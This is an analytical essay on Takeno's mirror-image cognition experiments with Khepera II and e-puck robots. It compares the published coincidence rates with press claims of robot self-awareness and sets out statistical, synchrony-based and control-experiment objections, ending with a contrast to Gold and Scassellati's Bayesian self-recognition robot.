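They also use the delay to look for the moment when a part of the body stops being one's own. On their graph, the curve for the delayed robot dips below the curve for the ordinary controlled robot. They describe this as the point where the robot "had to abandon" its recognition of the partner as part of itself and started to treat it as other. However, the two curves come from separate runs. The experimenters could see the crossing by overlaying them, but they describe no way for the robot to compare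 its current rate with the rate from another run. They write that they have drawn no conclusions about this evaluation and that it needs further study.

### The rates side by side

The table combines the papers of 2005 and 2008, because they concern the same experiments.

| Partner | Khepera II (papers of 2005 and 2008) | e-puck (paper of 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | about 70% | about 95% |
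| Controlled robot | about 60% | about 76% |
| Controlled robot with delay | no such condition | about 36% |
| Other robot | about 50% | about 49% |
| Random robot | in the 2005 design; no rate in the 2005 abstract or the 2008 paper | no such condition |

In both sets, the mirror image had a higher rate than the controlled robot and the other robot. Its rate rose by 25 points from the Khepera II to the e-puck, and the controlled robot's rose by 16, while the other robot's hardly changed. Komatsu and Takeno attribute the success of the new mirror experiment to the modules for feelings. But they changed the robot and the network at the same time and report no run of the e-puck without those modules, so better sensors or motors could also explain the higher rate. The mirror could matter as well, but they do not describe it.

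Takeno and his colleagues conclude that the mirror result does not depend on the type of robot and that their system could produce conscious functions in all types. Their tests on two small wheeled robots with infrared sensors support only the narrower claim that the mirror image also scored highest on a second robot model.

In the 2008 and 2010 papers, the experimenters do not state how many times they ran each condition, how long a run lasted or how many steps the program counted. They give every rate as "about" a round figure or a whole number, with no range, standard deviation or statistical test. When Takeno writes that the rate for the mirror image was "always" higher than for the controlled robot, he may mean in every run or at every moment of a single run.

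These omissions matter most for the Khepera II, where only ten points separate each partner from the next. The order would be secure if the rate for one partner varied by two or three points between runs, but if it varied by fifteen, a single run of each could easily have produced a different order. The e-puck's rates are further apart, with 19 points between the mirror image and the controlled robot, but the same question applies to them. Further details may be in the six-page 2005 conference paper or in Takeno's book, whose contents list from Routledge includes a chapter called "Physical Demonstration of Successful Mirror Image Cognition by a Robot".

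## What did the papers and the press claim?

Takeno's group had received some press coverage before the mirror robot. In 2006 Takeno listed a Nikkei item from January 2005 and a Discovery News story from 2 September 2005, in which Staedter (2005) wrote of robots that would express their feelings and "begin to exhibit personal taste". Staedter's story on the mirror robot followed on 21 December, and the technology sites that covered the robot in the next day or so based their reports on it.

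### The Discovery News story

The headline was *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness*. In the article, Staedter makes the milder claim that the robot is "a big step toward developing self-aware robots" and adds that the technology could eventually lead to robots that express emotions.

Staedter quotes Takeno directly only once, on his view that consciousness in humans is basically "a state in which the behavior of the self and another is understood". Staedter paraphrases the rest of his argument, including the group's case for a shared middle layer and the claim that imitation, which requires seeing a behaviour in another and instantly transferring it to oneself, is the best evidence of consciousness.

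If Takeno was right that imitation is the best evidence of consciousness, he did not need the mirror, because the robot could imitate another robot before anyone showed it its reflection.

The only outside comment came from Thomas Bock of the Technical University of Munich, who said that "the innovative part" was "the independent nodes in the hierarchical levels that can be linked and activated". In the sentence Staedter quotes, Bock praises the architecture but does not mention the mirror or consciousness.

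Staedter uses the coloured lights as evidence of what went on inside the robot. The blue light flashed when the robot recognized a behaviour in another robot while imitating it. In the run with two robots, Staedter took the flashes to mean that the self robot "understood" that the other was imitating it. Takeno's papers support less than this, because the blue light shows only that two labels agree, and the program he describes has no label for which robot is copying the other.

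Near the end, Staedter writes that the robot understood that the mirror image was itself "70 percent of the time", a figure that other sites repeated. Staedter also writes that Takeno's goal was to reach 100 percent in the coming year. The 70 percent claim is not a quotation, so it is unclear whether Takeno put it that way. In the group's papers, 70% is the coincidence rate with the mirror image, which counts matching actions, not successful recognitions.

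Staedter wrote that the blue lights fired "less frequently" at the mirror, which conflicts with the rates in Takeno's 2008 paper. Takeno nevertheless cites Staedter's story in that paper as the place where the details of the experiments appeared.

### How the story spread

The gadget site Engadget covered the robot the same day in *self aware robot spells doom for us all* (2005). The writer leaves the "heavy philosophical questions" to the comments and presents the rest as fact, including that the robot could identify its mirror image "with 70% accuracy". The writer also says the robot did this by means of its blinking lights, which could easily have led readers to conclude that it recognized its own flashing. In Staedter's story, the lights only displayed what the network had computed.

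Boing Boing's *selfaware robot* (2005), posted a day later, is more careful. It calls the result "arguably a step toward self-awareness", puts quotation marks around "understood" and leaves out the percentage. But it opens by stating flatly that researchers had built a robot that can recognize itself in the mirror.

On Slashdot, a discussion site for technology news, Staedter's story drew 362 comments, which include some of the earliest dated objections to this robot. Their writers used pseudonyms and had little to go on besides the news story. Some misread it. One thought that the robot recognized its own "face" by computer vision, when in fact it compared movements. Others raised points that any assessment of the robot has to deal with:

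- One asked whether the robot would still recognize itself if someone secretly put a goatee on it, which is close to Gallup's mark test.
- Another suggested that a robot of a completely different build could fool it by mirroring its pattern of movement.
- A third wrote that the experiment shows only that the robot can detect "which of two images its movements affect". If the robot controlled a traffic light, it could detect that connection too, but this would not give it a sense of self.
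- Several pointed out that people born blind become self-aware without ever using a mirror.

The robot also had defenders. One argued that a machine must be able to distinguish itself from others before it can be self-aware, and that earlier robots could not do this. This defender claimed only that the robot had one component of self-awareness, so the critics could also be right.

### Takeno's booklet and the TechRadar report

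Takeno answered the reactions in August 2006 with a booklet called *The Self-Aware Robot*. Neither of the group's 2005 conference papers has that term in its title, but Takeno adopted it from the press after the Discovery headline, and the subtitle of his later book includes "Self-Awareness". Reporters also presented his match rate as a recognition rate.

In the booklet, Takeno calls the robot the "world's first successful result of mirror image cognition". He writes that more than 26,000 websites carried items about it within a couple of weeks, but does not explain how he arrived at that number. He also writes that six months later his work still came first among researchers' reports in Google searches for "self-aware". He acknowledges that opinion on the web forums was divided, and promises to summarize both sides and answer the questions they raised.

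He also thought that artificial intelligence was at a "deadlock" and that an understanding of consciousness would get it moving again. He predicted that the research would lead to cars that drive on to a safe place if the driver loses consciousness, interpreters that understand jokes and irony, and robots that nurse and comfort the elderly. He thought it might even become possible to revive people who have lost consciousness. The mirror experiments do not test any of these predictions.

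The most inflated figure appears in J Mark Lytle's report for the technology site TechRadar, *Self-aware robot may help restore lost limbs*. Lytle writes that the Meiji researchers had "perfected" an artificially conscious robot that recognizes itself in a mirror "almost 100 per cent of the time". He gives no source for the number. The closest rate the group published is the 95% of the 2010 experiments, which is again a rate of matching actions. Lytle also writes that the robot expresses "its feelings" about each situation through the coloured lights, but Staedter's account of the lights does not suggest this.

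Lytle writes mainly about artificial limbs. When people who have lost an arm or leg see the remaining one reflected in the place of the missing one, they may feel the missing limb again. Lytle attributes to the Meiji team the idea that the robot's acceptance of its reflection could be applied to human brains, and suggests that artificial limbs might one day "feel". Takeno proposed a narrower version of this idea in his 2008 paper.

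### The "100%" of 2008

*A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition* still gives about 70% for the mirror image, although its title suggests that Takeno had reached the target Staedter reported. Takeno applies the 100% to the robot's recognition that its image is closer to the self than the controlled robot is. But Takeno made that comparison himself, by setting the results of two separate experiments side by side. The robot's program, as he describes it, only compared its current rate with a fixed threshold.

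In the paper's introduction, Takeno declares "100% success" and a completely physical explanation of the problem. In the abstract, he makes a much smaller claim, calling the result a "first example toward explaining physically" the human ability. He writes that he had reconsidered the experiments in light of comments made since 2005.

By then others had reported robots that recognize themselves. Takeno cites a 2004 paper by Michel, Gold and Scassellati and a 2007 paper by Pentti Haikonen, and classes both as "engineering-based" work that cannot account for human cognition and consciousness. He starts from a definition of consciousness and builds a robot to fit it, and he thinks only such a method can explain consciousness as a whole. He compares his choice to preferring Copernicus's sun-centred system to the earth-centred one. But the distinction concerns how the programs were designed, not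 what the robots did in front of a mirror. Takeno also concedes that a program unrelated to consciousness could perform the same functions. If so, the robot's behaviour at the mirror cannot show which kind of program it was running.

Near the end of the paper, Takeno asks whether the self robot can tell itself apart from any other robot, and answers, "No, it can't." If another robot has better mobility or sensing than the self robot, he writes, the self robot will judge it to be part of itself. Better equipment would raise the coincidence rate only if the other robot used it to copy, so he presumably means a fast and accurate imitator. This is close to the objection raised on Slashdot about mirrored movements. Takeno uses it as the basis for his hypothesis about artificial limbs rather than treating it as a weakness.

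### From the robot to people

Takeno reasons that if the self robot accepts a sufficiently capable partner as part of itself, a person's brain should accept an artificial limb that outperforms the person's own. He calls this the "Artificial Limb Hypothesis" and expects people who have lost limbs to welcome it. It concerns whether a limb feels like one's own. Lytle suggests that the limb itself could have sensations, but Takeno does not. The hypothesis depends on the brain using something like the robot's 60% rule, and Takeno offers no measurements on people to show that it does.

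Takeno applies the same idea to phantom limbs, the sometimes painful feeling that a lost limb is still there. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran relieved such pain with a mirror box, which shows patients the reflection of their remaining limb. Takeno believes his result that one's mirror image is part of one's own body provides "the physical grounds" for this therapy. Like the robot, the patient sees a movement that fits a command. But the patient already has a sense of the missing limb, and Takeno describes nothing comparable in the robot.

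Takeno also presents his experiments as a physical demonstration of the "mirror stage" proposed by the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, in which infants recognize their reflection, become aware of their body as a whole and gradually establish a self. However, he also says that a system must be able to tell its own behaviour from that of others before it can recognize its mirror image. His robot therefore needed this distinction in advance, and its designers supplied it, whereas Lacan thought the mirror helps to form the self. To support Lacan, an experiment would have to show a robot acquiring something from its time at the mirror, and Takeno reports no such change.

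He also argues that human recognition must always be ambiguous, because the mirror rate stays below 100%. If a machine cannot match its own reflection perfectly, he reasons, the same limit must apply to the brain, which is a biological machine exposed to interference. His examples are people who cannot tell whether one point or two are touching their skin, and doctors who misdiagnose internal disorders. He grants that scientists already accept that human recognition is ambiguous, and says the real mystery is why people feel certain of what exists when their senses are so unreliable.

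The "Brain-MoNAD Hypothesis" is the most ambitious of these ideas. Information circulates within the brain and between the brain and the body, and it also circulates in a MoNAD. Since a robot built from MoNADs succeeded at mirror image cognition, Takeno thinks it natural to suppose that the brain has a similar structure, and that this could be a first step towards explaining consciousness physically. The inference is weak because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as when a calculator and a schoolchild both add. Evidence would have to come from the brain itself, for example from a circuit with the MoNAD's two loops, but Takeno cites only general facts about how signals pass between regions.

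### Claims after 2008

Komatsu and Takeno are more cautious about consciousness in their 2010 paper. They grant that it has no universally accepted definition, call self-consciousness their "most important goal", and conclude only that they believe "it is possible to achieve self-consciousness in their conscious system". On other points they are as bold as before. They call awareness of one's image in a mirror a proof of self-consciousness, and they write that their robot "cognizes mirror images with a high success rate of 95%". This presents a match rate as a recognition rate, much as Staedter and Engadget had done five years earlier.

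In January of that year Raúl Arrabales gave a more sceptical reading of the 2005 experiments. On Conscious Robots he accepts that the robots pass the mirror test "in some way", with an accuracy of 70%, but is "reluctant to claim that they are self-conscious". He would instead credit them with access consciousness, in Block's sense, of the image they recognize.

Takeno repeats the claim of priority in his book. In the abstract of the chapter *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind*, he describes the robot as the one that passed "our mirror image cognition tests for the first time in the world". He adds that people consider mirror image cognition to be the source of self-consciousness. In 2008 he had treated it as a sign of self-consciousness rather than its source. Another chapter discusses whether the robot deserves the label "self-aware", which websites had given it.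 The publisher's description of the book says that future machines "will have their own feelings" and behave "according to their own consciousness".

The boldest wording in interviews with Takeno is often the interviewer's. The introduction to MEPhI's *Professor Jun'ichi Takeno* (2017), an interview published by a Moscow university, describes the mirror as one of the first tests for consciousness, which only humans, chimpanzees, jays and monkeys can pass. Takeno says that his group's task had been to build a system that recognizes itself in a mirror "like all sentient beings with consciousness", and that they had "reached this milestone". His wording implies that every conscious being can recognize itself in a mirror, but many animals that show signs of consciousness fail the test. He is modest about the larger goal. He calls his explanations of the mind hypotheses, says that science knows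 only some basic things about consciousness, and expects that work on a full analogue of the human mind will probably never end.

In his 2018 article for Meiji University, Takeno says that the robot still takes its reflection for another, though a special one. But he also says that his self-referencing program makes it possible to explain "most of the functions of the human brain", including emotion and creativity. He writes that the Discovery Channel "broadcasted" the results and that Reuters and the Associated Press reported them, although in 2006 he had described the Discovery item as a web story. He thinks the media took an interest because they agree that robots need a human kind of consciousness to become partners to people. The university notes that the opinions are the author's and not its own.

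In *Roboter werden bald ein Bewusstsein besitzen* ("Robots will soon possess consciousness"), the transcript of a German podcast interview (Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, 2021), Takeno explains why he relied on movement. One dark, rainy evening in Freiburg, he saw another Asian family approaching along the shop fronts, then realized it was his own family reflected in the unlit windows. A silhouette has no distinctive features, so he concluded that movement must be the key.

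Takeno then gives the coincidence rates as about 75% for the mirror image, 60% for the controlled robot and 50% for the other robot. He says the robots were e-pucks, but the numbers are close to those of the older Khepera II and far from the 95% and 76% that he and Komatsu had published for the e-puck. He later calls the 75% a recognition rate, meaning the rate at which the robot recognized the reflected image as its own. His answers are mostly heard through a German voice-over, so the term may be the translator's, but the explanation that follows leaves little doubt about the meaning. In the same interview he describes the robot's self as a symbol that a program inside the robot generates, which anyone can inspect. By that definition the robot has a self, and so does any program that keeps a label for its own state.

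When asked how long it would take to build a self-aware artificial intelligence, Takeno replied in English that he could not estimate this. But he believed his experiments "demonstrate an access to the core parts of human consciousness".

### Other robots at the mirror

Reports on later robots used the same vocabulary. The small robot Qbo said "This is me. Nice" after a person told it that the image was its own, but The Mary Sue's *This Robot Recognizes Itself in a Mirror* denied that this made Qbo self-aware. The robot Nico at Yale used a mirror to work out where its arm was. A BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Robot Learning To Recognize Itself In Mirror* presented Nico as about to take a "landmark test" of self-awareness. Gizmodo's *No, we didn’t just create a self-aware robot* criticized the website KurzweilAI for reporting that Nico was already self-aware.

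## Do the numbers show that the robot could tell itself from another?

Takeno's claim about consciousness depends on a narrower one, that the robot could tell its own reflection from another robot. Critics have published very little about the figures behind it, so most of the objections to the narrower claim follow from the group's own numbers and the specifications of its robots.

### A match rate is not a recognition rate

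A recognition rate is the share of cases a system gets right, so measuring one requires many cases with known answers. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, measured this rate for a humanoid robot that had to pick out its own body in camera images that also showed another body. On images not used in training, it chose correctly in 99.69% of real images with a human beside it and 99.50% of simulated images with an identical robot beside it. Guessing between two bodies would have given 50%.

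The coincidence rate is the share of steps within a single encounter at which two actions match. The program decides between "self" and "other" only after counting these matches. A robot with a rate of 70% at the mirror could therefore class its image as "self" every time, nearly every time, or only most of the time, depending on how many steps it counts.

A reflection always moves with the robot, so the 70% is the share of steps on which the sensors and network read the reflection's movement correctly. In front of another robot, a mismatch can be a misreading or a real difference in behaviour, and the 50% figure does not separate the two.

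The group could have measured a recognition rate by putting the robot in front of each partner, say, fifty times and reporting how often the program's answer was right. They would also have had to decide which answer is right for the controlled robot. If the question is whether the robot is facing its own reflection, "self" is wrong, because the controlled robot is a separate machine. If the question is whether the robot is facing something it controls, "self" is right, because Takeno counts the controlled robot as part of the self robot's body. The program has only two classes and cannot label the reflection differently from a robot on a cable.

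The 100% in Takeno's title is a recognition rate of a sort, based on his own comparison, in which the mirror image always scored above the controlled robot. How much this proves depends on how many comparisons he made, which he does not report. Even with ten successes in ten independent comparisons, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, since a system that fails that often would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty. With thirty successes in thirty, it could be as high as about 10%.

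The repeat with e-puck robots did not meet the same standard. If Komatsu and Takeno had stopped the runs while the cable-controlled robot was ahead of the reflection, they would have had to conclude that this robot was closer to the self.

### How often the 60% rule would go wrong

The rule is a decision made from a sample, so it can go wrong by chance. The size of the error is easy to calculate if each partner has a fixed true rate and the steps are independent, like tosses of a weighted coin. For a true rate p and a run of n steps, the probability that the program classes the partner as "self" is

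P("self") = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from 0.6n to n

where k is the number of matching steps and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k steps match.

Takeno's wording varies on whether a rate of exactly 60% counts as "self". This matters in short runs, so the table gives both versions.

| Steps | Rule for "self" | True rate 70%, classed as "other" | True rate 50%, classed as "self" | True rate 60%, classed as "self" |
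|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% or more | 10% | 21% | 59% |
| 25 | more than 60% | 19% | 11% | 42% |
| 100 | 60% or more | 1% | 3% | 54% |
| 100 | more than 60% | 2% | 2% | 46% |

Over 25 steps, the program would misjudge its own reflection, or an independent robot, about 15% of the time on average. A partner with a true match rate of 50% produces 12 or 13 matches on average, typically varying by 2.5, so reaching 15 is not unusual. The errors fall to about 2% over 100 steps, and both error rates are below 1% with about 150 steps.

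A longer run does not help with a partner whose true rate is 60%, because the measured rate gets closer to the threshold but is still about equally likely to fall just above or just below it. Takeno set the threshold at the controlled robot's reported rate. On his figures, then, the robot would class what he calls a part of its own body as "self" only about half the time. He gives the rate only as "about" 60%, and a slightly higher true rate would help a little. At 62%, the program would class the controlled robot as "self" about 70% of the time over 100 steps.

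Real steps are not independent, however. A robot tends to drive the same way for several steps, and one misreading can cause the next mismatch, so matches and mismatches come in clusters. If neighbouring steps have a correlation r, a long run of n steps carries about as much information as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. If r is 0.6, 100 steps are equivalent to about 25 independent ones, so the larger errors in the table apply.

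The papers do not give the number of steps. The Khepera II's sensors take a new measurement every 20 milliseconds, according to the manual from its Swiss manufacturer, K-Team. If the program counted one step per measurement, a one-minute run would contain 3,000 steps, enough to make the chance errors for the mirror image and the other robot negligible, even with strong clustering. But a robot hardly moves in 20 milliseconds, so the program may well have used longer steps. At one step per second, a one-minute run would contain only 60 steps.

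Chance also affects the ranking of the partners. If the true rates were 70% for the mirror image and 60% for the controlled robot, the controlled robot would still score higher about 7% of the time in a single 100-step run with each partner, and about 23% of the time in 25-step runs.

### The rate measures synchrony

Even if the runs were much longer, the way imitation works would still raise a question about what the rate measures.

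An imitator that copies its partner perfectly but one step late disagrees with it only on steps where the partner changes its action. Its coincidence rate is therefore 100% minus the share of those steps. If the partner changes on 30% of steps, the rate is 70%, the same as Takeno's figure for the mirror image. Partners that change on 40% and 50% of steps give 60% and 50%, his figures for the controlled robot and the other robot. The same imitator could therefore produce all three results with partners that differ only in how often they change their action.

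The classification also depends on how late the copy is. Suppose there are three possible actions, and a partner that changes action is equally likely to switch to either of the other two. If the partner changes on 30% of steps, an imitator two steps late matches it only about 54% of the time. In 49% of cases the partner did not change during those two steps, and in 4.5% it changed and then changed back. One extra step of delay would move the partner from "self" to "other", although it behaves exactly as before.

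Imitation makes it harder for the robot to tell itself from another. Someone unsure whether a figure in a shop window is their reflection can make an unexpected movement and watch whether the figure follows. Takeno's robot mostly follows its partner instead, which raises the agreement between the two whoever the partner is and makes another robot look more like its own reflection.

The three rates are still meaningful. They fall in the order one would expect if the program were measuring how closely two machines' movements match in time, since a reflection has no lag, a cable adds little and an independent imitator needs time to react. That would explain the order without Takeno's idea of increasing "complexity".

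The delayed cable used in 2010 made it possible to test synchrony separately from control. The delayed robot still obeyed the self robot's commands, while the other robot chose its own actions, so a measure of control should have scored the delayed robot much higher. In Komatsu and Takeno's results, the delayed robot scored about 36% and the other robot 49%.

The 36% is also close to what two unrelated machines would score. If each performed three actions equally often and independently of the other, they would agree a third of the time. They would agree more often if both favored the same action. For example, if both drove forward on half the steps, backed up on 40% and stopped on 10%, they would agree 42% of the time. It is hard to say whether the delayed robot scored above chance without knowing how often the robots performed each action.

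Takeno could reply that people rely on synchrony too. Infants do so early on, and Chen and colleagues cite work on adults, who can come to feel that a body part is their own when the movements they see are in time with those they feel. So timing is a reasonable cue to start from, and a delay might weaken the impression of self.

Still, animals that recognize themselves can tolerate some delay. *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* describes an experiment with five chimpanzees, three of which recognized themselves in mirrors. When these three saw themselves on video, either live or delayed by one to four seconds, they were better than the other two at removing stickers from their own heads. The experiment was small, and the chimpanzees, unlike the robot, could also see what they looked like. But a chimpanzee that already recognizes itself seems able to connect a delayed image of its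 movements with its own body, which the robot's program cannot do.

### Takeno's own answer

Takeno also concedes that the self robot cannot tell itself from every other robot, because it will mistake one with better movement or sensing for part of itself.

This explains why Takeno's 100% is conditional on all the robots having the same specifications. An identical robot does not pass as "self" because it is no faster than the robot it copies. Without that condition, the distinction between self and other fails.

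Takeno adds that no conceivable "super-robot" could do better than the self robot's own mirror image. Even if this were true, the program could still accept another robot as its reflection, because it compares one partner's rate with a fixed threshold. Any partner that scores 60% passes, even if the reflection would have scored more. The 2010 results also count against the claim, since the controlled e-puck outscored the mirror for a time.

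Given the concession, the robot can at best distinguish partners that keep up with its movements from those that do not.

### The missing controls

Four further tests would have shown more clearly what the program was responding to. The group published results for none of them, although it could have run all four with its equipment or something close to it.

The simplest control is a plain wall. The Khepera II detects its surroundings only through eight infrared sensors, according to *Khepera2 IR Sensors Report* (Bureau, 2002), a technical document written for the manufacturer. A flat mirror in front of the robot reflects much of the sensors' light straight back, so the robot probably detects mainly its own beam rather than a second robot's body. A wall also reflects the beam, though more weakly, and the reading also changes when the robot moves. If the wall scored as high as the mirror,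 the mirror would have contributed nothing to the result.

The wall might score higher if the program treats it as a partner standing still. The robot would copy it by stopping, and the two would then agree at every step until the distance module made the robot move. This is the same case as the one-step imitator, but with a partner that never changes its action. A wall, a parked robot or a cardboard box could then pass the 60% threshold and count as "self".

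The sensors also respond very differently to different surfaces. Bureau found that white paper pushed the front sensors to their maximum reading at 1 centimetre, while a reflective surface did so at any distance up to 7 centimetres and was still detectable at 20. Bureau also warns that the standard setting may not be sensitive enough to detect another Khepera at longer distances. A mirror could therefore give a stronger signal than a robot, and the program might read it more reliably for that reason alone. But a sensor at its maximum no longer registers changes in distance, which could cause misreadings close to the glass. Either effect would make the mirror's rate different from the other partners' for reasons unrelated to the self. Neither could explain the gap between the controlled robot and the other robot, because they were the same machine.

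Showing the robot a recording of its own movements would test whether the live connection matters. In *Using self-view television to distinguish between self-examination and social behavior*, Marten and Psarakos (1995) ran a similar test on two bottlenose dolphins, alternating live television images of them with playback of the same footage. The adult male made elaborate open-mouth movements in front of the live image but usually just watched the playback. The two images looked alike, so his behaviour must have depended on whether the image responded to him.

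The Meiji group could have done the equivalent by recording the commands from a run at the mirror and having the controlled robot carry them out later. This partner would change its action as often as the reflection had, but it would not respond to the self robot. *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot* mentions a random robot from 2005 that was also unresponsive, but its movements may have changed more or less often than a reflection's. The lag example shows that this alone could alter its rate. If the recording scored nearly as high as the mirror, most of the 70% would come from imitation and the pace of the movements. The difference between the two rates would show how much the live connection adds.

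Takeno expects the self robot to take a partner for part of itself if the partner can finish copying a movement before the self robot next compares the two actions. A Khepera II with the standard sensors may have to wait up to 20 milliseconds for its next reading before it can detect that its partner has moved, but a robot with quicker sensors and motors could test the prediction. A series of partners, each a little faster than the last, would show how fast an imitator has to be before the self robot takes it for part of itself. The controlled robot comes close to the fast end of this series, since it gets its commands without having to detect anything, and it is at or above the threshold in both sets of experiments.

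The test also needed a threshold fixed in advance. Takeno took the 60% threshold from the controlled robot's measured rate and then applied it to the runs he had already compared. Almost any threshold between 50% and 70% would have put the mirror image and the other robot in different classes, so the rule could hardly fail on those data. A fair test would set the threshold first and then collect new runs, much as Chen and colleagues tested their robot on images it had not learned from.

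Komatsu and Takeno state no threshold for the 2010 experiments. The choice of threshold matters more there, because two of the robots obeyed commands sent by cable. Takeno argued in 2008 that the threshold should come from something that obeys the self robot. By that rule, the ordinary controlled robot gives a threshold of 76% and the delayed one gives 36%. If the threshold were 36%, the independent robot, at 49%, would also count as "self".

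### The best reply

The strongest evidence in Takeno's favour is that the three main conditions came out in the same order on the Khepera II and then on the e-puck. The mirror image scored highest, the controlled robot came next and the independent robot came last. If the rates had only reflected chance, the second experiment would have repeated the order of the first one time in six. The gaps were also wider on the e-puck. If the true rates were 95% and 76%, two runs of just 25 independent steps each would put the controlled robot above the mirror image only about 2% of the time. The old threshold of 60% would also have correctly classified the mirror image and the independent robot in the e-puck experiment.

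The same order recurred, so the original result is unlikely to have been an accident. This supports a modest version of the narrow claim: in these conditions, with identical partners, the program gave a reflection a higher score than an independent robot.

However, the second robot was fairly similar to the first. GCtronic's *e-puck Robot Specifications* lists eight infrared sensors that measure the proximity of objects up to 6 centimetres away, and the group again used infrared to detect the partner. Any peculiarity in how such sensors respond to a mirror could have affected both robots.

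More importantly, the synchrony explanation predicts the same order whichever robot is involved. Finding that order again therefore supports equally the view that the program recognized itself and the view that it measured how closely two machines moved in time. The two views predict different results for a body that obeys the robot after a delay, and the delayed e-puck's 36% favours synchrony.

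## Could a program with no "conscious system" do the same?

Takeno obtained his scores with MoNADs, the recurrent networks he designed to fit his definition of consciousness. If a program built without that definition would get much the same scores, the scores are not evidence for the definition.

### A minimal program

A rival program would need to store only four things: the last sensor reading, the robot's own last action, the number of steps so far and the number of matches. At each step it would do the following.

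1. Read the infrared sensors and work out how the gap to the partner has changed.
2. Allow for the robot's own movement by looking up a fixed table of nine cases, which gives the partner's action as forward, stop or back.
3. Add one to the number of steps. If the partner's action was the same as the robot's, add one to the number of matches and light the blue lamp.
4. Divide matches by steps, and report "self" if the result is 60% or more.
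5. Choose the next action: back up if the partner is too near, advance if it is too far, and otherwise copy it.

Steps 3 and 4 come from Takeno's own description of his robot, and step 5 does what he assigns to the imitation and distance modules. The main difference from his robot is in step 2, which uses a table instead of a trained network.

The score such a program gives a partner depends on two quantities. Let e be the share of steps on which the program misreads the partner, and d the share on which the partner really does something different from the robot. If a misreading is equally likely to land on either of the two wrong actions, then

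coincidence rate = (1 − d)(1 − e) + d × e/2

A reflection never acts differently from the robot, so d is zero and the rate is 1 − e. The Khepera II's 70% therefore means its program misread 30% of steps, and the e-puck's 95% means its program misread 5%. With these values of e, the formula gives the real disagreement for each of the other rates.

| Partner | Khepera II rate | Real disagreement | e-puck rate | Real disagreement |
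|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 70% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Controlled robot | 60% | 18% | 76% | 21% |
| Controlled robot with delay | – | – | 36% | 64% |
| Other robot | 50% | 36% | 49% | 50% |

By this estimate, the controlled robot failed to match the self robot about a fifth of the time on both machines, so the cable worked about equally well on each. The controlled robot scored 10 points below the reflection on the Khepera II and 19 points below it on the e-puck. The estimate attributes the larger gap to the e-puck's program misreading less, which let more of the real difference show in the score. These values are fitted to the published rates and do not predict them. They also assume that a program misreads every kind of partner equally often, which may not be true of a mirror.

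The formula doesn't depend on how the program reads its partner, so any program with the same error rates would get the same scores. The minimal program should therefore reproduce most of what the group reported. It would imitate its partner, score the reflection above the controlled and independent robots, and class a fast enough imitator as "self". A delayed cable should also lower its score sharply, because the drop probably comes from copying one step late, which the minimal program also does.

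The group does not publish the sensor readings, so nobody can judge whether such a program would match the actual percentages. A table might misread more often than a network that also uses what it recognized one step earlier, because that memory could smooth out noise. The e-puck's 5% error rate would be harder to match than the Khepera II's 30%. It is also unclear whether the false detections at the start of the e-puck's mirror run came from the network, the sensors or the robot's starting position. The group could find out whether the two programs are equally accurate by recording the sensor readings from one mirror run, noting the true movements from video, and giving the same readings to both.

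The program could even improve on the original if it stopped copying its partner and drove on a random schedule. If it changed its action on 60% of steps, a perfect imitator that was one step late would disagree with it 60% of the time. With the Khepera II's error rate, the formula gives 70% for the reflection and 37% for the imitator, a gap of 33 points, compared with the 20 Takeno found. The motors would have to keep up with such frequent changes, but the example gives an idea of how much copying its partner reduces the robot's ability to tell a reflection from an imitator.

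### Robots that learn what their own movement looks like

Other researchers have built robots that separate self from other by methods they describe in full. Michel, Gold and Scassellati (2004), whom Takeno cites, built a robot that learned how long after the start of an arm movement its camera usually detected motion. The robot classed motion that arrived within that window as its own. In *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, Gold and Scassellati show that timing of this kind also works with a mirror, and describe how a robot might extend the method to parts of its body that are not moving.

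A learned delay would change the result of Komatsu and Takeno's cable experiment. If the delay was constant, a program that compared the partner's action with its own action a moment earlier would find a close match, and could keep treating the delayed robot as part of itself. But an imitator also copies with a delay, so the more delay a program accepts, the more easily it would mistake an imitator for part of itself. Learning the delay from the robot's own body would give a principled limit, because the program would then mistake only imitators as quick as that body.

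Timing alone can also fail when a person happens to move at the same moment as the robot. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, describe a replacement for an earlier timing method of theirs that is much less prone to this error. They used Nico, a humanoid upper body with the proportions of a one-year-old. For each object in view, Nico's program compares three explanations of why the object is moving or still:

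- "Inanimate": apparent motion is random noise, with a fixed small probability at any moment.
- "Self": the robot's own motors cause the motion, so the object should mostly move when they run and stay still when they do not.
- "Animate other": the motion has the same kind of cause, but the motors belong to someone else, so the program has to infer whether they are running.

The program multiplies together the probabilities that each explanation gives to successive observations. It then weights the results by how common each kind of object is assumed to be, with 80% for inanimate objects and 10% each for "self" and "other". The "other" model is a copy of the "self" model with the motor information hidden.

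Nico first watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. Every few seconds the arm moved to a random position, which took about a second. All the probabilities began at 0.5, so the program assumed no connection between motors and motion. After four minutes it estimated the chance of seeing motion at about 73% when the motors were running and 11% when they were not. Its estimate for random noise was 2%.

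These numbers make the method quick. If an object moves while Nico's motors are running, the motion is about 36 times more probable under the "self" model than under the "inanimate" model (0.73 against 0.02), so one observation is enough to overturn the starting odds of 8 to 1. Nico can distinguish a person from itself when the person moves while Nico's arm is at rest. Such motion has a probability of 0.11 under the "self" model, but up to 0.73 under the "other" model once that model has inferred that the person is active. The camera system supplied about nine observations a second, so the evidence against "self" built up rapidly.

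Gold and Scassellati then fixed the learned values and gave Nico a mirror. Afterwards Nico watched Gold for two minutes while he sat still, drank water and juggled at various times. They repeated the whole procedure, including the learning, 20 times. In all 20 trials, the program classed the mirror image as "self" after one full arm movement and Gold as "animate other". Unlike Takeno's 70%, this is a proper recognition rate, though with only 20 trials the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

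The test was easier than Takeno's in one respect, because Gold was not trying to copy the robot. The program registers only whether something is moving, so a person who started and stopped with the arm would probably be classified as "self". Gold and Scassellati also say that Nico did not take a complete mirror test. It put its real arm and the reflected arm in the same category, but did not learn its appearance or use the mirror to reach for a mark.

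### Three identical robots at one mirror

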